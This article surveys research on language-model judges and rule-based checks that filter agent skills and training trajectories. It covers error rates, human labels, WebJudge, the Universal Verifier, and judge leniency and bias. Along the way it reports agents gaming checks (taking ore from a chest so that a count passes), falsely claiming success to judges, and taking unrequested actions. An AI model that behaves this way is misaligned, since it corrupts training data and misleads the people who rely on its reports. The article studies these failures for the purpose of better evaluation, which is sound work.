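# Language-model judges and programmatic checks for filtering generated skills and training data

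## Deciding which generated skills and examples to keep

Language models can write programs, instructions and worked examples far faster than people can read them. Developers who want to give this output to an AI agent (a model that acts step by step in a game, a browser or other software) or train another model on it need an automatic way to discard the bad part. One common method is to ask a language model, called a judge, whether the work meets the requirement. Another is a programmatic check, which is code that applies a fixed rule, such as comparing an answer with a stored solution or running a unit test (a short program that calls the new code and compares the result with the expected one). Both methods make mistakes, and those mistakes carry over into whatever the developer builds from the accepted material.

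The procedure is much the same everywhere. A model produces an output, called a candidate, and a gate accepts or rejects it. The gate may be a judge, a program or a mix of both. Accepted candidates go into a library that an agent draws on, or into a training set. Rejected ones are discarded or go back to the model with criticism for another attempt. The loop then repeats, often with a model that builds on previously accepted candidates, so an early error can affect later ones.

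*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers on skill libraries, describes verification as the selection mechanism of the whole process, because plausible skills are easy to generate and a library improves only if verification filters them well. SkillsBench, a benchmark discussed in *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence that filtering matters. Curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that the agents had generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. This shows that an agent can do worse with its own skills than with none, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of filtering alone, since the two groups of skills may differ in more than vetting.

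### Three kinds of candidate

A skill is a stored procedure that an agent can reuse. Jiang and colleagues give it four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that picks the actions, a condition for when to stop, and an interface through which an agent or another skill can call it. The policy may be executable code or instructions in ordinary language, which are often kept in a file that the agent loads when a matching task comes up. The third kind of candidate, the training example, can be a question with its answer or a trajectory, which is the record of an agent's observations and actions during one attempt at a task.

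The type of candidate limits the choice of gate. A developer can test code by running it, but Li notes that the quality of written advice shows only indirectly, through a judge's opinion or success on later tasks. For a trajectory, the gate can check the final state of the agent's environment, or a judge can read the record.

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) represents the check on a new skill *s* as a function *V* that returns 0 or 1. The skill joins the agent's memory only if *V*(*s*) = 1. Of the 19 systems the survey compares, some use unit tests as the check, some use a judge, some use both, and at least one saves its skills without any check.

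### Three iron ore

For example, an agent in the game Minecraft might be told to "mine three iron ore". The agent writes a program, the program runs, and the gate determines whether to store it as a skill. The task appears in a hand-made list that Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, used in experiments with an agent that plays the game by writing code.

A judge receives the task and a text description of the inventory, such as "raw_iron: 3, stone_pickaxe: 1", and answers yes or no. A block of iron ore yields an item called raw iron, so the judge has to match the two names. Wang and colleagues put a worked example of this in the judge's prompt. *From Generation to Judgment (2024)*, a survey of judges, writes the general case as *R* = *J*(*C*₁, …, *C*ₙ), where *J* is the judge, the *C*s are candidates and *R* is the result. Judging one candidate, as a yes-or-no gate does, is called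 pointwise; with two or more, the judge compares them. If the judge returns a score instead of yes or no, the developer adds a threshold, such as accepting every trajectory that scores at least 4 out of 5.

A program needs no description, because it can read the amount of raw iron before the attempt, *b*, and after it, *a*, and accept if *a* − *b* ≥ 3. This check is environment-based because it uses the state of the world in which the agent acted. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines such a check as a deterministic function from the state of the game to success or failure, and offers 1,581 tasks that have one. It also offers 1,560 creative tasks, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside, that have no straightforward success rule. It uses a learned model for these tasks, since a program is not always an option.

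Either gate can give the wrong result on the ore task. If the agent returns with two pieces and says it has finished mining, the judge may misread the number or accept two as close enough. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, found a similar error on a shopping site. A user had asked an agent to buy a box of cereal, and the agent stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had "identified and purchased" the product. Judges can also reject successful attempts. Wang and colleagues report that their judge sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider.

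The program can count correctly and still accept a bad skill. Suppose the agent takes three pieces of raw iron from a chest instead of mining them. The count rises by three, the program accepts, and the library now holds a skill with "mine" in its name that works only near a chest containing raw iron. This is plausible because the functions that Wang and colleagues supply to their agent include one for taking items from chests. Programs also reject good work. A rule that counts "iron_ore" where the game gives "raw_iron" would fail every agent that mined the iron as asked. In a web task that Lù and colleagues describe, the stored answer was "Acadia National Park", and the check rejected an agent that gave the same name in a full sentence.

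### Counting the errors

Four outcomes are possible for any candidate. The numbers below are invented, for 100 attempts at the iron task.

| | Good candidate | Bad candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate accepts** | 36 (true positives) | 15 (false positives) |
| **Gate rejects** | 4 (false negatives) | 45 (true negatives) |

The base rate is the share of candidates that are good before filtering, here 40 of 100. The false positive rate is the share of bad candidates that the gate accepts, here 15 of 60, or 25%. The false negative rate is the share of good candidates that it rejects, here 4 of 40, or 10%. Recall is the share of good candidates that it accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. It equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are good, here 36 of 51, or about 71%.

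Precision and the false positive rate both concern bad work that gets accepted, but the false positive rate is calculated over all bad attempts and precision over all accepted ones. This gate rejects three quarters of the bad attempts, and still 29% of what it accepts is bad. Precision also depends on the base rate of good attempts, so it reflects the agent and its tasks as much as the gate.

Lù and colleagues choose precision as their main measure for judges of web agents because each false positive is a failed attempt that a model trained on the accepted trajectories will learn to imitate. A false negative only discards a good example, which usually matters less where new attempts are easy to generate.

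Some false positives do more harm than others, although the table treats them all alike. A judge that occasionally misreads a 2 as a 3 adds noise, while one that is consistently too lenient adds bias. The chest is worse still if the same gate supplies the reward during training, because the model can then learn to look for chests. A false positive that a model can learn to produce on purpose is called an exploitable error.

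### Who says which candidates are good

Filling in the columns of such a table requires a correct label for each candidate, and that label usually comes from a human. Lù and colleagues had six experts review 1,302 trajectories and took their answers as correct. On a subset with a second annotator, the two agreed about success in 89.3% of cases, and annotators discussed their disagreements until they could settle on a label. A judge's measured error rate therefore includes some of this human uncertainty.

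In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) define the quality of a gate as its agreement with a human oracle. Their labellers ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, which requires judgement. They accept rounding $5.95 to $6, but not buying a warranty nobody asked for. If the user named one booking site and the agent reserved the table through another, they assume the user mainly wanted the table. Another team could reasonably judge these cases differently, and the same gate would then have a different error rate on the same trajectories.

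The standard used to evaluate a judge is sometimes another fallible filter. Lù and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the best judge agreed with the rule-based checker of WebArena, a set of web tasks, 80.6% of the time. In their own data, which covered five benchmarks including WebArena, the official rules rejected 44% of the trajectories that experts considered successful. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes in the earlier study may therefore have been the checker's. In the iron example, a stricter test would be to rerun the stored program in a fresh world without chests. This would expose the chest trick, but it could also fail a sound program that happened to start far from any ore.

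### Evidence, criterion and repeatability

The line between judges and programs is blurred. A judge can call a program to do its counting. Rosset and colleagues have a model award points for each criterion in a rubric, then compute the final score by arithmetic. A model can also write the program, which then applies the model's idea of quality. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) asked a model for 80 small programs, each scoring some quality of a good answer, and kept the most accurate. One example program scores logical coherence partly by the overlap in vocabulary between passages, using weights that the model picked. The programs vote on which of two answers is better, and doubtful cases go to a judge. On their own, the programs agreed with the reference labels 78% of the time on average, compared with 86% for the strongest judge in the comparison.

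Labels in the literature can mislead for the same reason. In *Voyager*, GPT-4 decides whether to admit a skill, but Li lists this gate as a unit test, as do Badhe and colleagues. The agent's code runs in the game and error messages go back to the model, but Wang and colleagues chose GPT-4 as the judge to avoid coding a success check for each new task.

A gate's decision depends on the evidence it receives. The next table shows three unusual attempts at the iron task and what a gate would decide about each from different evidence, assuming it interprets the evidence correctly.

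| Evidence | Ore already held, none mined | Three taken from a chest | Three mined, one smelted at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final inventory | accepts, wrongly | accepts, wrongly | rejects, wrongly |
| Inventory before and after | rejects | accepts, wrongly | rejects, wrongly |
| Log of blocks the agent broke | rejects | rejects | accepts |

The table applies whether the gate is a model or a program. Taking the item from a chest can fool either one if it sees only inventories. *Player-1* (2026), a recent work on game-playing agents, uses a check that belongs in the middle row, since an attempt at one of its 100 harvest tasks succeeds if the agent acquires the item after the attempt begins. Even a check that uses the log can be wrong, because breaking iron ore with a wooden pickaxe yields nothing.

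Evidence that the agent produced itself needs special care. *Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives its Minecraft judge a chat log of the attempt but instructs it to use the log only as grounds for failure. This is sensible because a program can print "mined 3 iron ore" whether or not it mined any. On the web, Lù and colleagues saw a judge accept an agent's false claim that it had opened the product in the second row and second column, when it had opened one in the first row.

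Success criteria can be flawed whether a person or a model writes them. Liu and colleagues show their judge the inventory before and after the task, which should keep it from counting ore the agent already had. However, the instructions they wrote let a mining task pass if the item is in the current inventory *or* has increased. Read literally, this passes an agent that started with ore and mined nothing. When a model writes the criteria, Rosset and colleagues find that it often adds requirements the task never stated, which they call phantom criteria. For the iron task, it might require the agent to return to the surface. They also find that a model that writes the rubric and scores it in one step tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. They therefore have the model write the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the trajectory.

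The last consideration is repeatability. The counting program always gives the same verdict on the same two inventories, but a judge may not. To reduce this random variation, Rosset and colleagues can run the scoring steps several times in parallel, taking the median rubric score and a majority vote on success. Repetition doesn't correct an error that all the runs share, and a repeatable check can still be wrong. The counting program, for example, will accept the ore from the chest on every attempt, which makes the trick worth learning.

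## How language-model judges decide whether an agent succeeded

A model judges the iron-ore task by reading a line or two of inventory. An agent that works on a website or a desktop leaves a much longer record, with a screenshot and an action for every step, often some reasoning, and usually a closing message to the user. Only a few moments in this record determine whether the task succeeded, so designing a judge largely means choosing what to show the model.

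### From the task to a verdict

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe WebJudge, a judge that later work often uses as a baseline. They built it for Online-Mind2Web, their set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. One task is to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that meets several conditions.

WebJudge first asks a language model to list the task's key points. In this example, they might be the car model, its certification, a year of 2019 or later, a distance of at most 200 miles, and the lowest price. Next, the language model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance to the task from 1 to 5, and WebJudge keeps the screenshots that reach a threshold. Finally, the language model receives the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, and returns success or failure.

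Rosset and colleagues describe an attempt at the Porsche task in which the agent set all the right filters and sorted by price, but chose a car that was not the cheapest one visible in the results. WebJudge could accept this attempt if the key points left out the price, if the results page scored below the threshold, or if the model received the page but did not compare the prices. A human annotator made the same mistake at first, trusting the result because the agent's method looked sound.

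### What the judge reads

Judges make different kinds of errors with each type of evidence. In the table below, an accessibility tree is a text outline of the buttons, labels and other elements on a page.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | The visible state at the end | Missing a result that appeared earlier and then left the screen |
| All screenshots | Every state the agent saw | Overlooking one important image among dozens |
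| Accessibility tree | The text and controls on a page | Missing what only the image shows |
| Action history | What the agent clicked and typed | Taking an attempted action for one that worked |
| Agent's final message | The answer the user received | Believing a false claim of success |

The judge that came with WebVoyager, an earlier set of web tasks, reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the action history. Xue and colleagues left the final answer out of WebJudge because it often contained invented facts and because some agents don't return one. This keeps false claims in the answer from misleading the judge, but the judge then can't tell when an agent finds the right information and fails to report it. Rosset and colleagues mention an agent that had to list neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn. It found the right page and extracted the names but never gave the list to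 the user.

Another option is to show the judge the agent's final answer and tell it what to do when the evidence conflicts. *FocusMem* (2026), a paper on agent memory, uses a WebVoyager-style judge that reads the final answer and the last five screenshots, with a prompt that tells it to trust the screenshots over the answer. This only helps if at least one of those screenshots contradicts the answer.

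Judges seem to rely on text even when they have images. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 human-labelled trajectories from websites, phones and desktops, and tested 27 models as judges. Each judge saw the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's reasoning and actions. Removing all the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Removing only the reasoning lowered it by 1.8 points. Showing a different selection of screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5–7% of verdicts, compared with 6–9% when the same judge ran twice with some randomness in its output. Sun and colleagues think this reliance on the agent's own account is why a confident closing claim so often fools a judge.

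Screenshots mattered more in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which compared judges of phone agents on 931 trajectories from 59 apps. The simplest judge gained between 2.4 and 7.0 points, depending on the model, when it received up to 48 screenshots instead of only the last. Screenshots probably mattered more here because this judge saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning, so it had less text to use. But with the total number of pixels fixed, accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower with 192 tiny screenshots than with 48 larger ones.

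Wang and colleagues also examined the trajectories that at least four of five existing judge designs got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the model, there were 48 such trajectories, and 30 of them were successes that the judges rejected. In 12 cases, the judges focused on the last screen and missed that the agent had finished the task earlier. In 7, the change was not evident in any screenshot, so choosing better images wouldn't have helped. The most common false positives came from screens that looked right but contained the wrong answer.

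A judge can also work without images. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 web trajectories from AgentRewardBench, giving them the goal, the steps and the final page's accessibility tree, cut to 12,000 characters. The judges that generate a written response had a precision of 77–89% but a recall of only 35–65%. They often missed successes, perhaps because the evidence was often in an image or in the part of the page that was cut.

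*WebRetriever* (2026) describes NavEval, a judge that also reads the requests a page sends while the agent uses it, which can show whether a search filter took effect. The paper reports 97.0% agreement with humans on Online-Mind2Web trajectories, compared with 84.7–87.2% for three versions of WebJudge. However, NavEval ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the WebJudge versions ran on older or smaller models, so the gap can't be attributed to the request data alone.

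### The Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft released a more elaborate judge in April 2026, the Universal Verifier. It splits the work into many small calls to a model:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone and assigns points to each criterion.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
3. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the few most relevant screenshots and has a model extract what they show.
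4. A model scores the rubric from the agent's actions and text, then scores it again with the visual evidence.
5. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user didn't request.
6. A model decides whether the user's goal was met, and a last step classifies any failures.

Selecting screenshots separately for each criterion matters when a task has several parts. One such task is to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and then buy it on Amazon. Early screenshots show the magazine article, and later ones show Amazon. If a judge keeps only the screenshots most relevant to the task overall, it can keep those for one part and drop those for the other.

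Scoring the rubric twice helps expose invented facts. A model that sees the screenshots may use them to fill in support for a claim the agent made without basis. The first pass therefore checks the claim against what the agent did, and the second against what was on screen. In one case, the verifier caught an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper when the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

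**Process and outcome.** The verifier reports how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got the result. The process score is

*r* = (points earned on applicable criteria) / (maximum points on applicable criteria).

Some tasks have conditions, so the verifier drops any criterion that turns out not to apply. For example, a user might want organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. The verifier scores the outcome as yes or no. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall can earn full process points, but its outcome is still a failure. A gate for a library of working skills should require successful outcomes, while a developer collecting training data might also want sound attempts that a website blocked.

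The phantom criteria described earlier can reverse a verdict. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An older version of the rubric also gave points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had requested. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three criteria, the same attempt scored 5 out of 6 (0.83), above the 0.8 cut-off that Rosset and colleagues use for a process success.

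A rubric can also create cascading penalties, where an agent loses points several times for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. If the next criterion requires Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent loses points again. The Universal Verifier instead checks whether the agent reported the net worth of the person it had identified. The process score then drops only once, and the outcome is still a failure because the user received the wrong answer.

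A model that writes the rubric and scores the agent in one call fits the criteria to what the agent did, which can make the rubric too lenient. For the Porsche task, such a model might award points for correct filters and never include a check for a cheaper car.

Judges need to check for side effects separately because a rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong. One agent was asked to compare shipping costs for a coolant sensor at two shops, but it also put the sensor in a cart, which the task didn't call for. The agent could meet every criterion about shipping without the judge noticing this extra action.

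These steps require many model calls. The verifier made 65 for a trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria, not counting any repeated runs for a majority vote.

### How well it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, a benchmark they made from two sets of trajectories by Fara-7B, a small computer-use model. In-house experts labelled one set of 140 trajectories. Annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled the other set, 106 trajectories from Online-Mind2Web, with at least two people labelling each trajectory.

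They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater kept its own rate of yes answers but answered independently of the other. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the invented iron-ore table, the gate and the correct labels agree on 81 of 100 attempts. The gate accepts 51% of all attempts and 40% of all attempts are good, so chance agreement is 0.51 × 0.40 + 0.49 × 0.60, or about 0.50. Kappa is then about 0.62.

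The results for outcome verdicts were as follows, with the false positive rate as FPR and the false negative rate as FNR.

| Judge and model | FPR, 140 set | FNR, 140 set | κ, 140 set | FPR, 106 set | FNR, 106 set | κ, 106 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
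| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier accepted far fewer failures than the other judges in their original form, but it rejected almost a third of the successes. The WebVoyager judge had low kappas, although its original evaluation, with a different model and other trajectories, had given a kappa of 0.70. A judge's agreement with people on one set of attempts is therefore a poor predictor of its agreement on another.

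Giving the older judges a stronger model made them stricter. The WebVoyager judge's false positive rate on the first set fell from 0.45 to 0.10, but its false negative rate rose from 0.24 to 0.44. A WebJudge-style judge in *StructAgent* (2026), which used the newer model Qwen3.5-27B, was also cautious. It agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 trajectories, with 7 false positives and 14 false negatives.

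The verifier's near-zero false positive rate required both its design and a strong model. When Rosset and colleagues ran the whole verifier on GPT-4o, kappa on the first set was 0.53, well above the 0.31 of the WebVoyager judge with the same model, so the design clearly helped. But the false positive rate was 0.36. These results only partly support their conclusion that the verifier's advantage comes from its design and not from the model.

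Complexity alone doesn't guarantee a better judge either. In the phone study, Wang and colleagues found that their simple judge, which reads evenly spaced screenshots all at once, was never significantly less accurate than the five more specialised designs. WebJudge scored 3.1 points lower than the simple judge and used 20 times as many tokens (the units of text and image data that a model processes). Wang and colleagues didn't test the Universal Verifier, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

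### How far to trust these numbers

The first set is a favourable test because Rosset and colleagues also used it to develop the verifier, over 32 experiments. It is also small. The published rates imply about 59 failures, so a false positive rate of 0.01 means the verifier accepted less than one failure per run on average. Repeated runs with identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71.

The labels are the main problem with the second set. Annotators first labeled each trajectory without seeing the verifier's output, then saw its verdict and reasoning and could change their labels. The rates in the table use the final labels. With the blind labels, the verifier's false negative rate was 0.62 and its kappa was 0.39.

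Annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure after the verifier had pointed out a problem. In some cases the annotators had missed a real mistake, like the cheaper Porsche. But people may also defer to a detailed and confident explanation, and the experiment can't separate the two. Any deference would also make WebVoyager and WebJudge look worse, since annotators never saw the reasoning of either one.

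This affects the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Two annotators had a kappa of 0.57 before they saw the verdicts and 0.53 afterwards. The verifier's 0.58 looks comparable, but it comes from the revised labels. On blind labels the comparison is 0.39 with 0.57. (The annotators' kappa fell even though they agreed slightly more often, 82.5% of the time instead of 79.6%. They now called more attempts failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance.)

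Successes were also rare in the second set. The rates in the table imply only about 17 among the 106 trajectories, so each success the verifier wrongly rejected raised the false negative rate by about 6 percentage points. The rates also imply that the verifier accepted about 19 trajectories, of which about 12 were successes, so its precision was only around 62% despite the low false positive rate.

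### Near misses in long tasks

Fara-7B is a single small agent, and stronger agents may fail in ways that are harder to spot. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested judges on near misses without using an agent. People wrote pairs of similar instructions for desktop tasks and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Each recording was then paired with the other instruction, so that it showed competent work that didn't meet the request. In one example, the user wanted a triangle in a logo, but the 115-step recording showed a pentagon, which was still there after the recolouring and export.

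The benchmark has 523 good pairings and 850 bad ones, with a median of 121 steps. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good work accepted and the share of bad work rejected, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On the 528 hardest items, the best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for looking through the record, scored 80.9%, accepting 71.8% of the good work and rejecting 90.0% of the bad. Qwen 3.6 27B, which read the whole record at once, scored 77.6%, accepting 93.8% of the good work and rejecting 61.5% of the bad.

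When Lù and colleagues hid the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B called 98.9% of both the good and the bad pairings successful. The recordings all looked like finished work, so a judge could only find the errors by comparing details with the request. Judges identified unrequested side effects less often than any other type of failure. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which the agent posted a message in the wrong Slack channel. These results support a separate check for side effects, although the benchmark leaves out crashes, loops and other common agent failures.

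Sun and colleagues saw a similar drop on difficult cases from real agents. Their best judge was right on 89.7% of all trajectories but only 69.7% of a harder subset, mostly cases on which human annotators had disagreed. Because 70% of that subset were failures, a judge that rejected every trajectory would have done about as well.

### Judging individual steps

A verdict on the whole trajectory doesn't show where an agent went wrong or which parts are worth keeping. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) split 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. A judge then answered the same questions from the full trajectory.

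The scores below are macro-F1, out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall, and the macro version gives yes and no answers equal weight. The human score comes from a second person who labelled the steps independently. The judge is GPT-5.6-Sol at its highest reasoning setting.

| Question | Human | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does the step target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
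| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was close to human level at recognising completed subgoals but much worse at recognising progress and feasibility. People also found these two questions harder, but they still agreed well, with kappas of 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for feasibility. Whether a step counts as progress can be open to interpretation, for example when it adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug.

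More reasoning improved most of the judge's answers but made it worse at judging whether a subgoal was feasible. Annotators marked the subgoal as infeasible in 15.3% of steps. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 9.7% without explicit reasoning and in 5.1% at the highest reasoning setting. A developer could therefore use this judge to split a trajectory into completed subgoals and save each as a skill, but it would be a poor guide to whether an agent should have given up on a subgoal.

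## Leniency, bias and agreement among judges

Judges can accept bad work because they are lenient, biased or inconsistent, and each problem needs a different remedy. Suppose an attempt deserves 6 out of 10. A lenient judge scores every attempt a point too high, so it gives this one 7. A biased judge gives it 7 because the agent's report is long, but would give it 6 if the report were shorter. An inconsistent judge gives it 7 on one run and 5 on the next.

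A simple model of the score adds these faults together:

*s* = *q* + *l* + *b*(*x*) + *e*

Here *q* is the score the attempt deserves, *l* is the judge's leniency (negative for a strict judge), *b*(*x*) is the effect of an irrelevant feature *x* such as length, and *e* is random variation with a mean of zero. Averaging the scores from *k* runs of the judge divides the variance of *e* by *k*. Leniency and bias are the same in every run, so averaging does not reduce them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, concluded from an audit of 12 essay judges that repetition "sharpens a biased estimate".

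### What repetition can fix

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict, and for 28% of the questions more than 20% did. A majority vote needed 11 votes to match the 50-vote result with 95% probability. The test was hard because the answers in each pair were close in quality. Their order also varied at random between runs, so some of the changes in verdict may be order effects.

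Much of this inconsistency depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In Sunkavalli's audit, temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Yagubyan's judges became more consistent at temperature zero but still changed some verdicts.

A very repeatable judge can still be a poor one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on a measure of repeatability where 1 is perfect, but it had the strongest tendency of the 21 to favour an answer because of its position.

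Taking a majority vote over repeated yes-or-no verdicts helps only on candidates that the judge gets right more than half the time, and it makes errors more likely on candidates that the judge usually gets wrong. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) sampled verdicts on failed web tasks and found that only 48% were correct. Majority voting raised the judge's failure detection rate from 47% to 48%.

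### From a score to an acceptance

A gate that uses scores needs a threshold, and a judge's leniency can move scores across it. In the invented example below, two judges score the same ten candidates from 0 to 10. Judge 2 always scores one point higher than Judge 1, and the gate accepts any score of 7 or more.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
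| Correct label | good | good | good | good | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Judge 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Judge 1 accepts three candidates, all of them good, and rejects one good candidate. Judge 2 accepts six, including two of the six bad ones, so its false positive rate is 33% instead of zero. The one-point difference between the judges changes the results this much because three candidates sit just below the threshold. Calibration can correct this leniency, since raising Judge 2's threshold to 8 would make the two gates identical. But it can't separate candidates that a judge scored the same, such as D, E and F, so no threshold would let either judge accept D and reject the other two.

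Real judges can differ much more in leniency. Sunkavalli had 12 models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than humans did and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower, while the other models fell in between. The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. They barely reflected this difference because correlation measures how scores vary together and ignores a constant shift.

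One strict judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600, taking the human scores as correct. Sunkavalli then measured the judge's average offset from the human scores on 100 essays and corrected for it. This cut wrongful fails to 10% of all essays but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the decisions were still wrong, although the human scores came from online marking platforms and contain errors themselves.

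Changing the judge can change which items pass the filter, even if the threshold stays the same. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points. For four of the five version changes that Sunkavalli studied, scoring 20 essays with both the old and new versions was usually enough to detect the change.

### Leniency is common but not universal

Andrade and colleagues tested 14 model configurations as judges on about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks. The false positive rate, the share of failed attempts that a judge accepted, ran from 22% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Lite. False negative rates were between 4% and 20%. In one kind of error, the user wanted the cheapest product with some attribute, and the judge accepted an attempt in which the agent put the first search result in the cart without sorting the results or checking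 out.

Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to endorse the agent's actions "agreement bias." The judges saw screenshots and actions but none of the agent's text, so a persuasive closing message can't fully explain the bias. The judges often produced reasoning that justified the flawed steps. The bias was worse with weaker judges and stronger agents, and it remained when judge and agent came from different model families.

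One remedy is to have the judge describe what a good attempt would involve before it sees the attempt, using only the task and the first screenshot. The Universal Verifier similarly writes its rubric first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the false positive rate fell from 45% to 24% and the false negative rate rose from 6% to 12%. For GPT-5, the false positive rate fell from 22% to 13% and the false negative rate rose from 14% to 15%. Some of the added rejections may be correct, because the benchmark's rules accepted agents that bought the first result without checking that it was the cheapest.

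Judges of written answers are often too lenient. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge's most common error was to accept an answer that failed a criterion. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic checking and found that model-based checkers usually err towards acceptance. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. The review also describes an exception, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, so they may have been easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

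Even on the same task, equally accurate judges can err in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models check another model's answer to each of 600 difficult questions against the correct answer. Accuracy averaged 96.5% across all models and prompts. On 124 questions where at least 90% but not all of the judges agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false positive, while every error by GPT-5.5 was a false negative. Across all questions, a longer prompt with detailed rules and examples lowered the share of errors that were false positives from 81.3% to 52.4%. A judge that makes only two errors can still score 100% on this measure if both are false positives, so it is not a false positive rate.

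Most judges graded essays too strictly. In Sunkavalli's study, 11 of the 12 scored below the human reference. The 11 that also scored English essays were all harsher than trained raters, by 12% to 31% of the scale on average, while the two human raters differed from each other by about 1%. The type of question may explain some of this, because a judge that grades quality can always find something to criticise, while one that checks whether a task is complete has to notice what is missing. None of these studies tests that explanation.

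### Yes or no, a grade, or a list of criteria

A yes-or-no question needs no threshold, but it can make a judge more lenient. Andrade and colleagues let the judge rate a web task as a "partial success", which they counted as failure. When they removed this option, the share of failed tasks that the judge detected fell from 47% to 36%. The option had let the judge reject a near miss without calling it a complete failure.

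In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, judges agreed with people much better on individual criteria when both answered yes or no (macro-F1 of 0.72–0.76) than when they could also give partial credit (0.53–0.57). Some of this gap is expected, since agreeing on three labels is harder than agreeing on two. This result is compatible with the previous one, though they seem to conflict, because a single criterion is a narrower question than whether a whole task succeeded. A developer could reasonably use yes or no for each criterion and allow a middle grade for the whole attempt, as long as the gate rejects attempts that receive it.

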